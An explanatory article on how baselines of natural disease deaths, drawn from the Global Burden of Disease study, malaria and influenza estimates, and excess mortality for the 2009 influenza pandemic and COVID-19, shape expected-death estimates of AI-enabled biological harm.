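# Natural disease baselines in estimates of AI-enabled biological harm

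## How a baseline enters an estimate of AI-enabled biological harm

An estimate of AI-enabled biological harm gives the number of deaths that people could cause through infectious disease because an artificial intelligence (AI) system helped them. Estimators subtract the deaths they expect in a year without the AI system from the deaths they expect in the same year with it in use. The baseline is the level of harm or ability with which they compare the AI case. No terrorist has yet started an epidemic, so estimators work from expert judgement, trials with volunteers, and records of ordinary disease and past outbreaks.

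Much of the evidence about AI's contribution to biological risk comes from the companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, pointed out in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that every leading developer's safety framework refers to biological risk. It was concerned mainly because an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target and because advances in biotechnology have lowered material barriers that used to protect the public. Unlike a web page, a model can also answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong. The company still describes biological risk from AI as a low-probability, high-impact scenario.

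### From a test score to expected deaths

The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. One of the hardest is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 52%, according to figures collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

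*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. Only nine people completed it in all, too few to settle much, and the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. When the researchers pooled results across tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement with AI on a typical task, but that interval also included no effect. Models have improved considerably since then, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

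A decisive trial would still have measured laboratory success, and risk depends on more than that. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make this complaint about company frameworks generally: they set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only the source of a risk. How many people would try, and what an outbreak would do once it began, lie outside the test. Anthropic conceded the gap in its documentation for Claude 4, which Ho and Berg quote. The company was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". (Uplift is the improvement that an AI system makes to a person's performance or chance of success, compared with other tools.)

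To get from ability to deaths, Anterola and colleagues multiply three terms:

*expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success*

The estimator does the multiplication twice, once with AI and once without, and the difference is the counterfactual harm. If there are several kinds of attack, the estimator calculates the difference for each kind and sums the results.

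To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without AI one person a year attempts an attack, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1 million people. Expected deaths are 1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 a year. If an AI system raises the chance of success to 0.5% and changes nothing else, expected deaths rise to 5,000 a year, so the counterfactual harm is 4,000 deaths a year. This figure is a long-run average, because nearly every year would have no deaths and a very rare year would have a million.

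AI could affect any of the three terms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which splits the harm from catastrophic terrorism in the same way, rates it a "realistic possibility", with low confidence, that AI-enabled coordination will raise attempts, success and severity. There is a little direct evidence on attempts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious use of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. However, trying to misuse a chatbot falls far short of attempting an attack, so an estimator cannot simply count such cases as attempts.

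The middle term is itself a product of several probabilities, because an attacker has to get through several stages and a failure at any one of them ends the attempt. If the 0.1% above is a 50% chance of producing a sound plan multiplied by a 0.2% chance of carrying it out, an AI system that guaranteed a sound plan would only double the overall chance, to 0.2%. To reach 0.5%, it would have to help with the practical work too. Anterola and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why an AI system may score very high on tests of knowledge but change the risk only slightly, though they add that laboratory automation and biological design software are already lowering the practical barriers.

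### Three baselines under one word

Writers on the subject use "baseline" for at least three different things. The first is the natural disease burden, meaning the deaths and ill health from diseases that nobody released, by accident or on purpose. The second is the harm from human-caused outbreaks in a world without AI, which is 1,000 deaths a year in the example. The third is what an attacker could do with older tools such as a search engine.

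Murray and colleagues use "baseline risk" to mean the level of human-caused harm without AI, and they estimate it from historical frequencies and case studies. This works well enough for cybercrime, their test case, because there are many incidents to count. Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can observe any of the three terms in biology, because the rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era is effectively zero. Experts therefore supply the numbers, and no later data can correct them. A record with no attacks rules out high rates but is much less useful for distinguishing between low ones. Thirty years would pass without an attack about three times out of four if the yearly chance were 1 in 100, and almost always if it were 1 in 10,000.

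Experiments use older tools, such as internet search, as the baseline. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces how this baseline came into use. In an early study from 2023, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible. The study had no comparison group, so the students might have done as well with a search engine. Researchers at the RAND Corporation then ran a similar exercise with 45 participants and an internet-only group, and OpenAI ran one with 100 participants. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for the groups with AI, but both tested earlier models. In its own later trials, Anthropic found that people using Claude 4 models wrote much better plans than an internet-only group.

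Peppin and colleagues use the term marginal risk for what one AI system adds to the risk from tools that people already have. Its size therefore depends on which tools are counted. If earlier AI models had already raised the chance of success in the example from 0.1% to 0.4%, a new model that raised it to 0.5% would add 1,000 expected deaths a year compared with the existing situation, but 4,000 compared with a world without AI. A company could truthfully report either figure, and companies differ in which comparison their thresholds use.

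Participants at a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts said uneven biological data and the role of hands-on skill were obstacles to measuring uplift at all. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) that these limits make it "harder to set credible baselines".

### Natural deaths cancel, and come back

The natural disease burden ought to be the least important of these baselines. Add 10 million natural deaths a year to both sides of the example. The total with AI is 10,005,000, the total without it is 10,001,000, and the difference is 4,000, exactly as before. Had the natural figure been 7 million or 15 million, the answer would not have moved. (This assumes that the AI system leaves natural disease alone. One that sped up vaccine development would lower the natural figure on its own side, and the subtraction would then show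 a benefit. Estimates of misuse usually leave that out.)

An error in counting ordinary deaths matters when estimating the risk from AI because natural disease enters the calculation again in four other places, where it does not cancel.

The baseline supplies the number of deaths per successful attack. Because there has been no deliberate epidemic to learn from, Righetti (2025) calls the severity of natural pandemics a well-suited "direct proxy" for the deaths an attack would cause in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In a real estimate, the invented example's figure of one million deaths would come from a list of past epidemics. If a different reading of that list gave 400,000, the counterfactual harm would fall from 4,000 to 1,600, although nothing about the AI system or the attacker had changed.

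A release also has to be distinguished from natural disease. BioWatch, a US government programme to detect biological agents in cities, has struggled with false alarms, often from naturally occurring microbes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The opposite mistake is to classify a release as natural disease. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought estimates should consider whether the 1977 influenza pandemic came from a laboratory. With so few human-caused epidemics on record, reclassifying a single outbreak has a large effect on the base rate. If the record holds one in fifty years, the base rate is 0.02 a year, and reclassifying a second outbreak as human-caused doubles it.

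Natural disease baselines can also help people judge how much risk to tolerate. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates let people compare AI risks with better-studied ones, and they cite US aviation rules, which require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Righetti makes a similar comparison with disease and concludes that the present risk of an epidemic from a lone attacker, without further help from AI, is well below other public health priorities. In the invented example, the 4,000 expected deaths a year are 0.04% of the 10 million natural ones, which looks negligible, but they represent a yearly chance of 1 in 250 of an extra catastrophe that kills a million people. A reader may reasonably refuse to weigh that chance on the same scale as a steady toll. A large natural burden of disease also doesn't imply that more disease is acceptable.

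Finally, a baseline enters the death count of a single epidemic. Many victims are never tested or diagnosed, so researchers often estimate an epidemic's toll as excess mortality, which is deaths from all causes minus the deaths expected without the epidemic. Those expected deaths are a natural baseline, and a small error in them can cause a large error in the estimate. If 61 million people die in a year when 60 million would have died without the epidemic, the epidemic killed 1 million. If the true baseline was 60.6 million, only 1% higher, the epidemic killed 400,000. Righetti meets the same problem with COVID-19, for which one widely used dataset has 2.5 million recorded deaths in the first 72 weeks, while excess mortality over three years reached about 20 million. Part of that gap comes from the longer period and the rest from the method of counting, so an estimator who uses COVID-19 as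 a model for an attack has to choose which death count to use.

### Five times the risk, or 4,000 more deaths

An estimator can report the invented example as a ratio (five times the risk) or as a difference (4,000 more expected deaths a year). Both are correct, but they can rank two situations differently. In a second situation, there is still one attempt a year and 1 million deaths per success, but the attacker starts with a higher chance of success, 1%, which AI raises to 2%.

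| Chance of success | Expected deaths without AI | Expected deaths with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.1% to 0.5% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 4,000 |
| Rises from 1% to 2% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 10,000 |

The attacker with the poor starting chance is the greater worry when judged by the ratio, but the difference is larger for the more capable attacker, whose risk only doubles. The difference is the relevant number for estimating how many lives a safeguard might save, although what trials measure is closer to the ratio.

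Errors in the baselines also affect the ratio and the difference differently. If AI doesn't change the number of deaths per success, that number cancels out of the ratio. With 400,000 deaths per success instead of a million, the ratio in the first row is still 5, but the difference falls to 1,600. Disputes about how many people natural pandemics kill therefore mainly affect the difference.

The effect of an error in the no-AI chance of success is less predictable. Suppose the true figure in the first row was 0.01% instead of 0.1%. If experts had estimated the chance with AI directly, at 0.5%, the ratio would rise from 5 to 50, while the difference would rise only from 4,000 to 4,900. If the evidence was instead a trial showing a fivefold improvement, the chance with AI would also fall, to 0.05%. The ratio would stay at 5 and the difference would drop to 400. Unless an estimate states whether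 the chance with AI or the ratio came from evidence, readers cannot tell how much an error in the baseline would change the result.

Published estimates can also rank differently depending on whether the increase in risk is measured as a ratio or a difference. The median expert surveyed for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs reached certain abilities. The risk increases fivefold, or by 1.2 percentage points. Righetti estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, caused by a lone attacker or very small group, rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, which is a sevenfold increase but only 0.9 percentage points. Because the two estimates cover different events, the comparison doesn't show which forecast is more alarming. The percentages also don't give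 a number of deaths. Righetti's estimate of about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year depends on an assumption about the size of the epidemic, which comes largely from the record of natural epidemics.

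## The Global Burden of Disease study: counting deaths from everyday disease

The most detailed figures for the natural disease burden come from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a project of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. *Global Burden of Disease 2023* (Bhutta, 2025) dates the study to 1991. Its first results, in 1993, covered 106 conditions in eight world regions. The current edition, GBD 2023, covers 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories for every year from 1990 to 2023. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) presents its death estimates. *Causes of death across the life course* (Li, Charalampous and colleagues, 2026) still used that edition in September 2026.

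### How patchy records become deaths by cause

The best data on causes of death come from death registration, in which a doctor certifies the cause and a government office records it. Many poor countries register few deaths, so researchers also rely on verbal autopsy. An interviewer asks relatives about the person's last illness, and a doctor or a computer program infers a cause from the answers. GBD 2023 also uses surveys, censuses, cancer registries, police records and disease surveillance, for a total of 55,761 data sources.

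To see how the researchers process a death register, suppose a country's register lists 60,000 deaths for one year, and 5,000 of the death certificates give a lower respiratory infection, such as pneumonia, as the cause.

The researchers exclude a source if it captures less than half of all deaths, or if more than half of its deaths are assigned a seriously uninformative cause. GBD 2023 excluded 283 country-years of data under these rules. The invented register meets both standards, so the researchers can use it.

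Next, GBD researchers deal with certificates that list only a vague cause, such as "sepsis" or "heart failure". These entries, which the researchers call garbage codes, describe how someone died but not the disease that started it. The researchers redistribute these deaths among the likely underlying diseases. If 4,000 certificates list only "sepsis", they might assign 1,000 of them to lower respiratory infections, which raises that cause to 6,000 deaths, or 10% of the register.

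The register is also incomplete. The researchers estimate from separate work on population and mortality that 100,000 people died in the country that year. They multiply this total by the 10% share and get 10,000 deaths from lower respiratory infections, of which 4,000 were unregistered. (In practice they do this separately for each sex and age group.) They thereby assume that unregistered deaths have the same mix of causes as registered deaths among people of the same age and sex. Unregistered deaths are probably more common among people who live far from a clinic, so I expect this step to miss some deaths from infection.

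For 214 of the 292 causes, the researchers then use the Cause of Death Ensemble model. It fits many statistical models that relate death rates to other facts about a place, tests how well each one predicts data it has not seen, and combines the results. Naghavi and colleagues also use it to estimate deaths in countries without usable records, drawing on patterns in neighbouring regions. They publish an estimate for every place, year, sex and age group, so only the uncertainty interval distinguishes a figure for a country with no cause-of-death data from a figure for Japan.

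To get that interval, the researchers run the calculation 250 times, varying the inputs within their uncertainty. They discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results, and the remaining range is the 95% interval. An error common to all 250 runs doesn't widen the interval. For example, if relatives' accounts regularly lead interviewers to mistake other fevers for malaria, all 250 results could be too high.

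Because records arrive late, GBD baselines for the most recent years, especially 2023, depend more on modelling than those for earlier years. Each edition also replaces the whole series back to 1990, so analysts who cite different editions may give different numbers for the same past year.

### Eight million deaths, or nine, or ten

GBD 2023 estimates that there were 60.0 million deaths from all causes in 2023. Five of its disease groups consist of infections, and together they account for 8.17 million deaths, about one in seven. The table gives the estimates from *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* and lists some of the larger single diseases under their groups.

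| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory infections and tuberculosis | 4.34 million | 3.95–4.72 million |
| – lower respiratory infections | 2.50 million | 2.24–2.81 million |
| – tuberculosis | 1.01 million | 0.81–1.24 million |
| – COVID-19 | 0.80 million | 0.72–0.86 million |
| Enteric infections (mostly diarrhoeal diseases) | 1.27 million | 0.96–1.68 million |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted infections | 0.92 million | 0.80–1.07 million |
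| Other infectious diseases (such as meningitis and measles) | 0.84 million | 0.68–1.01 million |
| Malaria and neglected tropical diseases | 0.80 million | 0.39–1.39 million |
| – malaria | 0.67 million | 0.26–1.26 million |

The total depends on what counts as an infectious disease. Hepatitis B and C kill most of their victims years after infection, through cirrhosis and liver cancer, and GBD counts those deaths under non-communicable disease. Counting them as infectious disease deaths would add about 1.07 million and bring the total to 9.2 million. GBD's broader category, which combines infections with malnutrition and the complications of pregnancy and birth, includes 10.3 million deaths.

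The choice of year matters even more. By the same study's estimate, COVID-19 killed 9.42 million people in 2021, more than all five infectious groups killed in 2023. Any AI risk will therefore look much smaller against a natural baseline from 2021 than against one from 2023.

The World Health Organization (WHO) builds its own figures, the Global Health Estimates, from death registration, United Nations population figures, the work of its disease programmes and, for many causes, the institute's results. Because WHO relies partly on the institute's results, agreement between the two sets of estimates is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent estimates would be. In an editorial on GBD 2023, Bhutta writes that the study can still improve in accuracy, completeness and external validity.

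### The malaria dispute

Malaria deaths are hard to estimate with these methods because the countries with the most malaria have some of the poorest death registration. In 1999, Snow and colleagues complained that estimates had swung between "semi-informed guesses and wild speculation". *Is Malaria an Important Cause of Death among Adults?* quoted that complaint and found that little had changed since.

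*Epidemiology of Malaria in Endemic Areas* gives WHO's estimate of 655,000 malaria deaths in 2010. In February 2012, Christopher Murray and colleagues at the institute published an estimate of 1.24 million for the same year, nearly twice as many.

About three-quarters of the gap was in deaths among people aged five or over. Murray and colleagues estimated about 520,000 deaths in this group. WHO estimated that 86% of victims were younger than five, which left only about 90,000 deaths among older people. The usual view was that people constantly exposed to malaria as children become immune enough that few die of it as adults. The evidence against that view came largely from verbal autopsies, which many malaria specialists distrusted because so many diseases cause fever.

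Estimates of malaria deaths depend heavily on how fever is interpreted, as data from a study site in western Kenya show. *Age-Specific Malaria Mortality Rates in the KEMRI/CDC Health and Demographic Surveillance System* found that between a third and a half of the children who died had an acute fever beforehand. Yet the researchers attributed only 12% of deaths among under-fives in 2008 to malaria. For Africa as a whole, Murray's group had put the share at 24% and a group led by Black at 16%. Among people aged 15 or over at the site, malaria accounted for 3% of deaths in 2010. These results fit WHO's estimates better than the institute's, but they come from a single area where malaria was declining, and they too rest on verbal autopsies.

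The two organisations also filled gaps in the data differently. WHO started from its member countries' reports and used a separate set of estimates for young children, while the institute put the available mortality data into its own models. *Malaria mortality in Africa and Asia* describes both results as best estimates that fill considerable gaps. *Malaria policy advisory committee to the WHO* summarises WHO findings that in 41 countries, which together had 80% of the world's malaria cases, reporting was too poor or inconsistent to show whether malaria was rising or falling.

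Both organisations have since revised their estimates. WHO's 2018 report put malaria deaths in 2010 at 607,000, according to *Mosquirix™ RTS, S/AS01 Vaccine Development, Immunogenicity, and Efficacy*. In 2021 WHO adopted a new method for estimating the causes of child deaths. *Reflections on the 2021 World Malaria Report* explains that this raised malaria's share of those deaths from 4.8% to 7.8% and increased the estimates for the whole period since 2000. The institute has lowered its estimates, and its current series has 881,000 malaria deaths in 2000 and 670,000 in 2023, both far below its 2012 figure for 2010.

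WHO estimated 597,000 deaths for 2023, so the institute's estimate is now only 12% higher, but the uncertainty remains very large. The institute's interval for 2023 runs from 261,000 to 1.26 million, and its upper end is slightly above the estimate that caused the argument in 2012. WHO's intervals have also been wide. *Surveillance based estimation of burden of malaria in India, 2015–2016* cites WHO's 2015 range of 219,000 to 631,000 in discussing the continuing debate over estimates for India.

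The malaria interval is about a million deaths wide, roughly 80 times Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional expected deaths a year from AI-assisted lone attackers. The uncertainty about malaria doesn't affect that estimate, which counts only additional deaths, but it does affect a comparison between the two. The 12,000 deaths equal 1% of malaria's toll at the top of the interval and nearly 5% at the bottom.

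### Seasonal influenza

The GBD table of deaths includes influenza under lower respiratory infections. Doctors test few of the people who die of influenza, and it often kills by worsening another illness. WHO usually gives a range of 290,000 to 650,000 respiratory deaths from influenza a year. Danielle Iuliano and colleagues produced the estimates behind that range by measuring how far respiratory deaths in 33 countries rose above the expected level when influenza was circulating, and extrapolating to the rest of the world.

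The institute's estimate for 2017 was only 145,000. It counts deaths from lower respiratory infections caused by influenza, whereas the WHO range also includes other respiratory deaths, such as those of people whose chronic lung disease worsened after they caught influenza. Neither figure includes deaths from heart attacks triggered by influenza. Estimators who express a risk as a multiple of "a normal flu season" can therefore use baselines that differ by more than a factor of four without making a mistake.

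### What the funding cuts have done to the data

Much of what researchers know about mortality in poor countries came from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a US-funded programme that carried out more than 450 household surveys in over 90 countries between 1984 and 2025. Abdel Ghany (2026) reported to a UK parliamentary committee in *Written evidence* that these surveys were the only source for annual estimates of child or adult mortality in 86 countries.

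The US government ended the programme in January 2025 and cancelled a contract worth about $237 million that was due to run until 2029. The decision affected about 60 planned surveys, including those already in progress for 25 countries. For several months researchers could not request data for new projects, and some shared datasets without permission because they feared the archive would disappear.

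The Gates Foundation gave $39 million in July 2025 to keep the existing data available until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money also pays to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. Other data collection has stopped, as have training, technical support and research on survey methods. A United Nations task force reportedly plans to publish longer-term proposals in March 2027, but Abdel Ghany found no secure funding beyond the emergency grant.

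US cuts hit censuses, civil registration and the information systems that collect reports from clinics, as well as household surveys. In December 2026, Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day* reported that the US government had again failed to release its HIV data, so outsiders cannot judge whether its spending is saving lives as intended.

GBD 2023 stops before the cuts, so their effect on the estimates will appear in later editions. It may be hard to spot, because the models will still produce a number for every country. In the invented country above, losing a survey would make the estimate of 100,000 total deaths less reliable, and any error would carry through to the estimates for each cause. If cuts to health aid raise mortality while cuts to surveys stop anyone from measuring it, models that rely on earlier trends and neighbouring countries could miss part of the increase. The missing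 data would also make it harder to calculate excess mortality in a future epidemic, natural or deliberate.

### Deaths and years of life

A count of deaths treats the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old as equal. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which the GBD study introduced, takes age and illness into account. WHO, the United Nations and public health agencies now use it widely, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life:

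*DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability*

Researchers calculate years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by a standard remaining life expectancy. They derive that standard from the lowest death rates in any country, so a death at 20 counts the same in Niger as in Japan. They calculate years lived with disability by multiplying the number of people living with a condition by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death).

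Suppose two outbreaks each kill 10,000 people. In the first, the victims are about 80 years old and, by the standard life table, would have lived about 10 more years. In the second, they are about 20 and would have lived about 70 more. In each outbreak, another 50,000 people survive but spend a year with an illness that has a disability weight of 0.2.

| | Victims aged about 80 | Victims aged about 20 |
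|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Years of life lost | 100,000 | 700,000 |
| Years lived with disability | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| DALYs | 110,000 | 710,000 |

The death tolls are equal, but the second outbreak is more than six times as bad when measured in DALYs.

Real diseases differ in the same way. COVID-19 killed more people than malaria in 2023, but malaria caused the loss of 49 million years of life, compared with 19 million for COVID-19. The average was about 73 years per malaria death, because so many victims are small children, and about 24 years per COVID-19 death. The 4,000 additional expected deaths in the earlier invented example would represent about 95,000 lost years of life with COVID-19's age pattern and about 293,000 with malaria's. Estimates of AI-enabled harm usually count only deaths, so anyone who compares them with a natural burden in DALYs has to assume an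 age pattern for the hypothetical epidemic.

### Typical years and average years

Comparing AI risk with everyday disease can mislead even if every number is accurate. The 8.17 million infectious deaths in 2023 are the total for a fairly typical year with no new pandemic, while expected deaths from an attack are a long-run average. A fair comparison has to use the same kind of figure for both.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 50 million people. This would add 500,000 deaths a year to the long-run average for natural disease, but none to the count in a typical year.

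| | Typical year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Natural infectious disease | 8.2 million deaths | 8.7 million deaths a year |
| Additional deaths from AI-assisted attacks (earlier invented example) | 0 | 4,000 a year |

Comparisons within a column make sense. Comparing the 4,000 with the 8.2 million mixes the columns, because it counts rare catastrophes caused by people but leaves out those caused by nature. The mistake is small with these numbers, but it becomes serious when an analyst compares attacks only with the diseases that most resemble them. Seasonal influenza kills at most 650,000 people a year by WHO's range, so adding the invented pandemic, if it were influenza, would at least nearly double that baseline.

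Forecasts can have the same problem. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (2024), which extends GBD estimates to the middle of the century, presents its main scenario as the most likely future, with the caution that its framework does not cover every possible threat to health. At a 1% chance a year, the invented pandemic would have about a one in four chance of occurring at least once in the 29 years from 2022 to 2050. The most likely course of events would therefore include no such pandemic, but the average across all possible courses would include 14.5 million deaths from it.

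## Influenza in 2009 and COVID-19: reported deaths against estimated deaths

Calculating a long-run average that includes pandemics requires a death toll for each one. Published tolls for each of the two most recent respiratory pandemics, influenza in 2009 and COVID-19, differ several-fold, even though laboratory testing and electronic records existed during both. Most of the difference arises because some tolls count only confirmed deaths, which a doctor or laboratory attributed to the disease, while others are estimates that try to include deaths nobody attributed to it.

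### How 18,449 deaths became 284,400

A new strain of H1N1 influenza spread around the world from April 2009. By August 2010 WHO had received reports of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths. The true number had to be higher, because doctors tested only some of the victims, and the virus may be undetectable by the time of death (US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention [CDC], 2012).

The first global estimate came from Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic*. Death records for 2009 were not yet available, so they worked upwards from cases of illness. For each of three age groups, they calculated:

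*respiratory deaths = population × share who fell ill × share of the ill who died × adjustment for the country*

The estimate of deaths in the 2009 influenza pandemic used illness rates from 12 countries, rich and poor, but death rates among the ill from only five countries, all of them rich. Influenza probably kills a larger share of patients where health care is poor. The estimate therefore includes an adjustment based on how ordinary death rates from lower respiratory infections in each group of countries compare with those in the countries where mortality is lowest. As a result, the estimated toll depends partly on the natural disease burden, including any errors in counting everyday pneumonia deaths.

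Suppose 10% of a country's 10 million people aged 18 to 64 fall ill. If 0.05% of them died, as would happen in a rich country, there would be 500 deaths. If ordinary respiratory infections kill people there at three times the rich-country rate, the estimate rises to 1,500. The real inputs were much less certain. CIDRAP News' *CDC estimate of global H1N1 pandemic deaths* (2012) puts the share of ill adults under 65 who died at 0.018% to 0.159%. With the same threefold adjustment, that range would give 540 to 4,770 deaths in the hypothetical country.

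Dawood and colleagues estimated 201,200 respiratory deaths. They added 83,300 deaths from heart disease and strokes caused by influenza, using the ratio between the two kinds of death in five countries with suitable data. The total, 284,400 after rounding, is about 15 times the number of confirmed deaths.

The range usually quoted with the 2009 influenza estimate, 151,700 to 575,400 deaths, comes from the 25th and 75th percentiles of the results for each age group and country, though it is easy to misread as a 95% interval. With the 5th and 95th percentiles, the range for respiratory deaths alone is 39,000 to 1.3 million. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had given the team some advice, told CIDRAP News that he did not know whether the number was right, but that any reasonable estimate would be far above the confirmed count.

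### Starting from death records instead

A year later, for *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013) obtained death records that the earlier team lacked. These covered weekly or monthly deaths in 20 countries and territories with about 35% of the world's population, more than half of it in China. For each country or territory, the researchers fitted a statistical model that split respiratory deaths into a long-term trend, a seasonal pattern, and a part that rose and fell with the number of positive influenza tests. They attributed that last part to influenza.

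The researchers predicted death rates for the rest of the world from the rates in the 20 places with data, using ten facts about each country, such as its age structure, number of doctors and latitude. They compared the results of four methods with separate estimates for five more countries. The method they chose gave systematically higher death rates than the runner-up.

Influenza deaths were hardest to estimate among old people. So many of them die in any winter that a few extra deaths are hard to detect, and in some European countries the model's best estimate for all ages was below zero. The researchers therefore made two global estimates. They got 189,000 respiratory deaths using data for all ages. They got 138,000 by estimating deaths among people under 65 and scaling up, since that group had made up 85% of confirmed deaths in seven countries. Their overall range was 123,000 to 203,000.

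This is lower than the estimate by Dawood and colleagues mainly because it stops at the end of December 2009 and leaves out deaths from heart attacks and other non-respiratory causes. In Argentina and Mexico, where the pandemic was severe enough to detectably raise deaths from all causes, pandemic deaths from all causes were about twice those from respiratory causes. If the same ratio held everywhere, the toll for 2009 would be 300,000 to 400,000, although two hard-hit countries are weak evidence for a global ratio.

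The two studies agree fairly well on the number of respiratory deaths worldwide but disagree on where they occurred. Dawood and colleagues found the highest death rates in Africa, where they adjusted heavily for poor health care, and low rates in the Americas, where they made no adjustment. Simonsen and colleagues found the highest rates in the Americas. Their figure for South Africa, which came from death records, was many times lower than that of Dawood and colleagues. Because the regional figures conflict this much, the agreement on the total is weaker support than it looks.

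Simonsen and colleagues also applied their method to ordinary influenza and estimated 210,000 respiratory deaths in an average season, slightly more than the top of their range for the pandemic. The number of deaths alone therefore does not distinguish the pandemic from a normal flu season. But the people who died in the pandemic were much younger. People under 65 accounted for 62% to 85% of pandemic deaths in the two versions of the estimate, against 19% in an ordinary season. Dawood's team estimated that the pandemic caused the loss of 9.7 million years of life, 3.4 times as many as the same number of deaths would have caused with the age pattern of seasonal influenza.

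### Either side of 100,000

The number of epidemics above a certain size can depend on whether reported or estimated deaths are used. The 2009 influenza pandemic, for example, can fall above or below 100,000 deaths, the cut-off for human-caused epidemics in the expert survey mentioned earlier.

| Count for the 2009 pandemic | Deaths | Compared with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed deaths | 18,449 | Below |
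| Dawood and colleagues, respiratory deaths, 5th to 95th percentile | 39,000–1,315,800 | Either |
| Simonsen and colleagues, respiratory deaths in 2009 | 123,000–203,000 | Above |
| Dawood and colleagues, respiratory and cardiovascular deaths, 25th to 75th percentile | 151,700–575,400 | Above |
| Simonsen and colleagues, rough extension to all causes | 300,000–400,000 | Above |

The evidence favours a toll above 100,000 for the 2009 influenza pandemic, since the confirmed count is certainly too low and both central estimates exceed that threshold. Still, the choice between confirmed and estimated deaths affects the base rate. Only COVID-19 passes the threshold on confirmed deaths, but both pandemics pass it on estimated deaths, which doubles the frequency of such events over the same period. The choice can also affect forecasts, since two experts with identical views about an outbreak like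 that of 2009 could give opposite answers if one counts confirmed deaths and the other counts estimated deaths.

### Excess mortality and the expected number of deaths

For COVID-19, researchers relied mostly on excess mortality, the number of deaths that occurred minus the number expected without the pandemic. This measure doesn't depend on testing or diagnosis. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) estimates it for 194 countries. The paper also gives the excess as a percentage of expected deaths, which makes countries of different sizes and ages easier to compare. Peru's estimated excess for 2020 and 2021 was 97%, so nearly twice as many people died as expected.

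An estimator who lists the 2009 and COVID-19 tolls together is mixing two measures. Dawood's and Simonsen's teams tried to count the deaths that the 2009 virus caused. The COVID-19 figure is excess mortality, a net figure that also includes people who died because hospitals were full and subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented. For example, fewer people died of influenza during the mild seasons of 2020 and 2021, which lowers the COVID-19 figure.

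Researchers project expected deaths from earlier years. A simple average of those years is a poor estimate when the population is growing or ageing. Suppose a country's deaths rose by 10,000 each year, reaching 1 million in 2019. Continuing the trend gives 1.01 million expected deaths in 2020. The average for 2015 to 2019 is 980,000, so using it would add 30,000 to the estimate of excess deaths.

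For most countries, the WHO team fitted two splines (flexible curves) to monthly deaths from 2015 to 2019, one for the yearly trend and one for the seasons, and extended both into 2020 and 2021. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation did more to guard against a bad choice of curve. In *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, it combined six models of expected deaths, much as it does when estimating causes of death.

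### Countries without monthly counts

Only 100 of WHO's 194 member states had national monthly death counts for the pandemic. These included 51 of the 53 countries in WHO's European region but only 6 of the 47 in its African region. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* says that standard methods cannot estimate excess deaths for every country.

Msemburi and colleagues filled the gaps in several ways. Some countries, including China and Vietnam, had yearly totals, which the team divided among the months. India, Indonesia, Turkey and Argentina had counts for some regions or cities. The team scaled these up on the assumption that each place accounted for the same share of national deaths as before the pandemic. That assumption fails if the pandemic raised deaths by a larger or smaller proportion in those places than in the rest of the country.

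Other countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan and Ethiopia, had no usable counts. The researchers used countries with good data to estimate how excess mortality varied with reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of tests that were positive, lockdown rules, temperature, national income and earlier rates of diabetes and heart disease. They then used those relationships to predict the missing figures.

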